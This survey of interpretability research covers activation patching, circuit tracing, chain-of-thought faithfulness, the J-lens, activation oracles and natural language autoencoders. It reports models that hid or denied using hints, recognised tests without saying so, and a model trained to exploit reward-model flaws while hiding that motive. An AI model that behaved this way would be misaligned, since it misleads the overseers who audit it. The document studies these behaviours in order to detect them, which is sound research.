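Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way in which patching itself can mislead. Features often correspond to directions that cut across neurons, so researchers had begun to patch single directions instead of whole components. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (v·h(source) − v·h) v

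Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input x. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron therefore never affects the output, while the second could affect it but is always 0.

| Run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
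| Input 1, third neuron copied from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, direction (1, 1, 0) copied from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches change the output from 1 to 5, but the patch in the last row leaves the third neuron at 1. It uses the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, which is dormant in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the name task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Removing it should make little difference if the model really uses the direction. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that the wrong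 name scores higher than the correct one on average.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream passed the test, but the one in the MLP depended mostly on a part that has no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues suggested that edits like ROME's can work the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

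Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and argued that dormant paths are a real part of how a network represents information. They also applied the test to the third neuron of the small network, which obviously carries the input. After they removed the ineffective part of its direction, copying from input 5 into input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

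That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes the test. But the direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, so the small network is a poor place to try the test. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the network's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

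Wu and colleagues also argued that the GPT-2 result, a change in 4.2% of the answers, amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components normally share a task, so a few with such an effect could together change the answer. In any case, a researcher who has optimised a direction to produce a certain output can't treat that output as independent evidence. Patching the whole MLP is a useful further check, and here it had no such effect.

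### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablation can also fail to reveal parts that matter. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern in whole attention layers when a model recalls facts.

Removing part of a network can understate its normal contribution, because later parts may compensate. If an attention head adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and later parts add 2 extra points when the head is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 1 point. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, not just in artificial tasks. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied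 greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of the effect requires no backup component. Before a transformer produces its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. As a simplified example, suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths of 3 and 4, so their sum has a length of 5. Rescaling the sum to a length of 1 reduces the second contribution to 4/5. If the first is removed, the second is reduced only to 1, so it has more influence even though no component responded to the damage. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is missing.

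### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if every intervention worked as intended, more than one explanation could pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network can compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately.

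Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that on their own always gave the right answer. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 ways. They also searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms might run. Interventions perfectly confirmed 159 matches, including some for both algorithms.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

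These counts are high partly because the standard was lenient. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers by itself, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably exclude many that did. Méloux and colleagues discuss such stricter standards, but doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would identify the right one, because an explanation isn't wrong merely for needing one more neuron. They also consider the reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts behaviour or helps people change it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This reply is adequate if the goal is to control a model, but not if it is to learn which algorithm the model runs.

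*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that testing whether a network implements an algorithm becomes meaningless if researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers have to assume something about how networks encode information, for instance that features are directions, before a match can count as evidence.

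Three papers from 2026 examined the question in pretrained language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the input text while keeping the task the same led to circuits with different parts but the same function. A researcher might mistake these circuits for separate mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. Both papers may be right, since they varied different things. But a company that has to file an explanation with a regulator could get a different one by changing a reasonable choice in the analysis.

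*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers can therefore count the alternatives in each case, at least for small groups, rather than treat them as a general worry about all circuits.

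### Replacing part of the model

Finding the circuit for the name task took a lot of manual work. Transcoders were meant to make it easier to trace circuits for many prompts. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small so that researchers could calculate one feature's exact effect on another. The paper applied this method to the name task.

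Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The features a at layer ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

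where W and D are learned matrices. Replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with such features gives a replacement model. On a test that left out the easiest words, it chose the same next token as the original half of the time.

To explain a model's response to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model match the original exactly. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features don't reproduce, and they keep the attention weights and rescaling factors from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

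With those quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the "Texas" feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the output. A graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

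*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as one directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the longer path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

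Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing or replacing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line. The researchers took this as evidence that the model plans ahead, though they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

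By their own estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Ameisen and colleagues listed several things that the replacement model leaves out or gets wrong:

- **Attention.** The graph takes the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copies "Sally" from earlier but not why it attended to that word.
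- **Missing features.** For a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
- **Inactive features.** A model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, but the graph normally shows only active ones.
- **Different mechanisms.** A transcoder can produce the right activations in the wrong way. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later and then drifted apart.

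In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) added explanations of attention weights to the graphs. Anthropic had already released software that let other groups use the method on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In a joint project introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations replicated and extended the method. It is less clear whether the method needs transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues got much worse graphs from neurons, but Arora and colleagues found compact circuits made of neurons, which suggests it may not.

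### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into components instead of using a second network. The components have to add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists two versions from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, both by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, with other coauthors on the first.

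One can split the weights of the pixel network's first hidden neuron as

(1, 2, −2, −1) = (1, 0, 0, −1) + (0, 2, −2, 0)

The first component compares the outer pixels and the second compares the inner ones. The second hidden neuron splits in the same way with the signs reversed. For the row 1110, the network needs only the outer component, because the inner pixels match. If the weights were split into left and right halves instead, the same row would need both components. A method that minimizes the number of components needed would therefore select the first split, which also reveals the two comparisons that each neuron mixes.

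Some researchers instead train models whose weights are mostly zero, but parameter decomposition can start from an existing model. Goodfire's VPD, which Linsefors cited in the debate about superposition, is another version of parameter decomposition. The two comparisons in the pixel network are steps that people would recognise, but finding that a model needs only a few components doesn't by itself show that each one performs such a step.

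## Can a network's internal state be put into words?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce numbers and diagrams that a researcher still has to interpret. Some researchers have tried to get explanations in ordinary language instead, either from the model itself or from a second model that takes its activations as input. Anyone can read such an explanation, but it may be plausible without accurately describing what happens inside the model.

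### What models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether these steps give the real reasons for an answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and biased the prompts, either with solved examples in which the right option was always (A) or with a remark that favoured one option. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

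Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had used.

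Users who see only the final answer learn still less. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search. Two automatic graders measured overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

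A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model's answer and still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model read another model's explanation and predicted how that other model would answer a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model evaluated.

A model may also write out its steps after it has settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that a model's final answer can sometimes be read from its activations while it is still writing out its reasoning. Stopping early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Lindsey at Anthropic worried about the opposite problem, reasoning that models never write down. Both problems strengthen the case for reading the activations directly.

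### Turning an activation into a list of words

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the final state of the residual stream by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the residual stream h of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* points out that this method assumes earlier layers represent words the same way the last layer does.

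The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, drops that assumption. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026, introduced it with the formula

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

J is a matrix of gradients measuring how a small change to h changes the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Suppose the last layer represents "soccer" as (1, 0) and "rugby" as (0, 1), while a middle layer represents them the other way round, and the layers in between swap the two numbers. For a middle-layer activation of (0, 1), the logit lens gives "rugby". The J-lens correctly gives "soccer" because J swaps the numbers first.

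In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they swapped the J-lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swapping J-lens directions put the new item among the model's top five candidates 88% of the time.

They also split each concept's representation into the part that a few J-lens directions could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. So a small part of the activation controls what the model can report, and the J-lens leaves most of the activation undescribed.

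Anthropic invited an outside review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which found the experiments on intermediate steps more convincing than those on reports. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out "France", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers, swapping France for another country changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. The reviewer still expected the J-lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others. It could miss twenty-two, for example, because many models write numbers one digit at a time and so have no single token for it.

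A reader of the review then tried to use the J-lens to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counts words scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. In October 2026 Anthropic described a refined version, the J++ lens, which works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings. It identified intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

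### Asking questions about an activation

A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, the other model plays the game Taboo and has to make the user guess "tree" without saying it. When the researchers gave an oracle that model's activations, its answers revealed both the goal and the secret word.

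According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines three kinds of task:

- answering questions about conversations,
- making yes/no classifications, and
- predicting the text before or after a series of activations.

The last of these creates a problem called text inversion. An oracle can learn to reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any language model could. Such an answer may be correct, but it contains nothing a person couldn't learn by reading the conversation.

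*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests in which text inversion could not help, and oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, but it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A forum post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracle had an AUC of only 0.55 when predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

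*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports improvements from better conversations and from using activations from several layers and positions. It predicts larger gains from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have such a task. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that the code between the two halves is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the half that writes the passage the activation verbaliser and the half that turns it back into an activation the reconstructor. Both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training has four steps:

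1. **Warm start.** The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and guesses what a model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. **Describe.** The verbaliser receives a new activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description.
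3. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its error smaller and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from departing too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat many times. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

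FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

This measure does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while the FVE rose.

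### What the autoencoders found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began its answer, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of it. This led the auditors to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. They searched the data and found such examples.

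In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own answer instead of the tool's, and an attribution graph supported this account.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, descriptions pointed to such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction:

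- It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text.
- It rose when they added a steering vector for test awareness to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed level when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would pass the same checks. The checks therefore support the claim that the model distinguishes tests from real use, but not the stronger claim that it believes it is being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a mention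 did not reflect it.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (programs that score answers during training) and to hide this motive. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

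The improvement is clear, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. When the agent could search the documents from which the model had learned about the flaws, searching alone worked well and adding the NLA did not help.

### Can a false description rebuild an activation?

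NLA descriptions often contain invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28% of its claims about people, places or other entities and 24% of its claims about details. For example, given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA might name a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true.

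They also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code that only the reconstructor could decode. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting a single true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a single false one. But the pattern was noisy, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

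Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it describes the activation's role correctly. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to identify the state, the second half could be false without affecting the score. They add that the deletion test covered only claims about the text, while auditors care mostly about claims about the model's reasoning.

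*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this worry on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another from a warm start for which they had told Claude to make every statement false.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
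| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote about the text was false. One probable reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each description about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Training also made the normal NLA's descriptions less accurate.

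Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess in the warm start, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. But a false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn what it stands for.

The experiment shows that a high FVE is not evidence that the claims are true, but its accuracy figures probably don't apply to larger models. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

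There is better evidence that descriptions contain real information about the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the original text for almost all of the 32 question wordings. Its activations therefore contained information that was missing from its direct answers.

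But Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used on mathematics problems. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Adding that reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims more accurate and did little harm otherwise.

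### Tracing a description to its source

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation does not contain. This is a particular concern in the auditing benchmark because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already encoded knowledge of the reward-model flaws. A correct lead may be useful to an auditor whatever its source, but the auditor can't treat it as a reading of the model's internal state at that token.

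*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) proposes a design that makes a decoder's answers easier to trace. An encoder compresses the activations into a few active concepts from a learned list, and the decoder must use those concepts to predict the text that follows. When the decoder later answers a question, researchers can see which concepts it received. They still have to work out what each concept means, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

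Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6, like the smaller model in the earlier study of rhymes, seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words as well, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, and the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

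In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not name the new output. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but say it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

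Most descriptions never go through such a test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps identify the causes of ordinary behaviour. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts and reran the models to see which edits changed the behaviour. An AI agent then predicted the effect of an edit, either from the conversation alone or with the help of an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions.

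The tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. In one case, an NLA description helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. Elsewhere the descriptions missed the cause or misled the agent, which cancelled out such gains. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

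Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours they studied were simpler than those in Anthropic's audits, where a model might write code to fool a grader and researchers can't always rerun the situation with one thing changed. But they note that most published audits don't compare what researchers learned from the tools with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript.

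## How has the standard for a good explanation changed?

Since 2016 researchers have asked for clear definitions, tests with people, faithfulness, falsifiable claims, and comparisons with untrained networks. They have rarely dropped an earlier requirement, and they now disagree about which ones matter most. Whether a method such as a natural language autoencoder works depends on what people require of an explanation. The autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if most of its statements are false, and even a true statement may not help anyone predict what the model will do.

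### Defining the word and testing the quality

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covered several ideas. He argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. One of his examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

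Lipton distinguished transparency, or how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, or what else we can learn from it. Transparency can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that every part has an intuitive meaning, or that we understand how the training procedure behaves. Anyone can read the branches of a huge decision tree, but the whole tree may be harder to work through than a small neural network. Even the weights of a simple linear model can mislead. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

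These distinctions help researchers say what they mean by "interpretable", but they don't provide a test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three kinds of test.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work, or part of it | Do doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation? |
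| Human-grounded | Laypeople doing a simplified task | Can people predict the model's output from the explanation and the input? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Does the method produce a smaller decision tree than its rivals? |

The last kind, which uses a formal measure such as the size of a decision tree, takes little time or money. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate after experiments with people had shown that the measure tracks something they need. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases in which human experiments would be unethical.

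To find out which measures suit which uses, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and experimental results in the cells. It might show, for example, that a bedside nurse and a social media moderator need similar explanations because both have to judge a single case quickly. They acknowledged that filling in the table would be expensive, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

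### What satisfies people and what is true of the model

Drawing on psychology and philosophy, Tim Miller reported in a 2019 review that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect a few selected causes rather than a complete list. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, wants to know what separates their application from a successful one. In 2017, Miller and two colleagues examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. Four of the papers cited relevant social science, one built on it, and none included empirical testing, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025).

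An explanation may match people's expectations and still be wrong about the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg insisted in 2020 on judging faithfulness separately from plausibility. Nauta and colleagues collected further arguments for this separation. If a heat map highlights the background of a photograph instead of the animal, a viewer can't tell whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on the background. People who reject the map because it looks unreasonable may be rejecting an accurate report of a bad model. Some researchers therefore objected to all user studies, arguing that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations.

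*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Explanations tended to improve people's sense of how well they understood a model, but results were mixed when researchers measured understanding objectively, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. A study that only asks participants whether an explanation is clear can therefore give a misleadingly good result. User studies need better tasks, but they are still necessary because no formal measure can show whether a doctor has understood an explanation.

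Faithfulness also has a weakness as a standard, because researchers test it in ways that measure different things. The experiments on saliency maps showed that the same method can pass one test and fail another. Moshkovitz and colleagues trace the long dispute over attention weights partly to this ambiguity. They add that a faithful explanation can be useless, as when a rejected applicant learns that they would have got the loan if they had been younger.

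### Claims that could turn out false

By 2020 saliency maps had failed several tests, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked why researchers had believed in them for so long. They blamed too much reliance on intuition, and pictures that give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. A researcher's scepticism, they advised, should grow with how intuitive a result feels. Their remedy was to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They showed how to improve one in four steps, using neurons that respond to a particular feature:

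1. **Very weak:** Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. **Weak:** If these neurons matter, we should find some. This could be false, but finding them would not show that the network needs them.
3. **Average:** If they are necessary for the best accuracy, switching them off should lower it.
4. **Strong:** Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for neurons that respond to curves more selectively. If the network instead relies on curves spread across many neurons, removing a direction that combines neurons should do more damage.

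The last version predicts the size of the effect and names a rival explanation with a different prediction. Leavitt and Morcos chose this example because of an earlier experiment, in which they penalised networks during training for having neurons that responded selectively to one class of image. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better. Switching off neurons in a trained network could not have revealed this, because that network had already learned to use them. The result doesn't contradict the later evidence that many neurons have one main function, since a network may have selective neurons without needing them.

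A testable prediction can come true for the wrong reason. For example, successful edits to a fact seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where a model stores it.

Researchers can judge an explanation more easily when they already know the right answer. In 2022 Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and two colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks and called for benchmarks that test whether methods are useful for tasks such as finding bugs. The following year Casper and colleagues published such a benchmark, for which they planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier so that certain patches or patterns in a picture would trigger wrong answers. They tested 16 feature attribution methods, which often failed to identify the trigger even in pictures that contained it.

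A similar warning comes from neuroscience, where Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is fully known. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Nobody can be sure which algorithm a network learned through ordinary training, so developers create benchmarks with known answers by forcing a network to use a particular algorithm or planting a flaw in it. The resulting network may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore good evidence that a method can find what developers planted, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws that arise by themselves.

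### The untrained network as a control

One easy test with a known answer is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. Researchers used this check on saliency maps in 2018, on probes at about the same time and on sparse autoencoders in 2025, each time to test a single method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes it a requirement for all interpretability methods.

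The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 tests on pure noise will come out positive.

The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a BERT language model whose weights are random. Some patterns in its activations were correlated with whether 300 film review sentences were positive or negative. A routine statistical correction would remove these findings. It would not help when a method's results are far better than guessing but no better than its results on an untrained network. For such cases the paper sets out a general test:

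1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights and apply the method again. Do this B times.
3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network does better than all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or 0.0099.

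The paper applies the test to linear probes, with 100 random networks for each task. In BERT, probes for positive and negative reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed the names, and about 38% after random layers had processed them. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than those on random layers.

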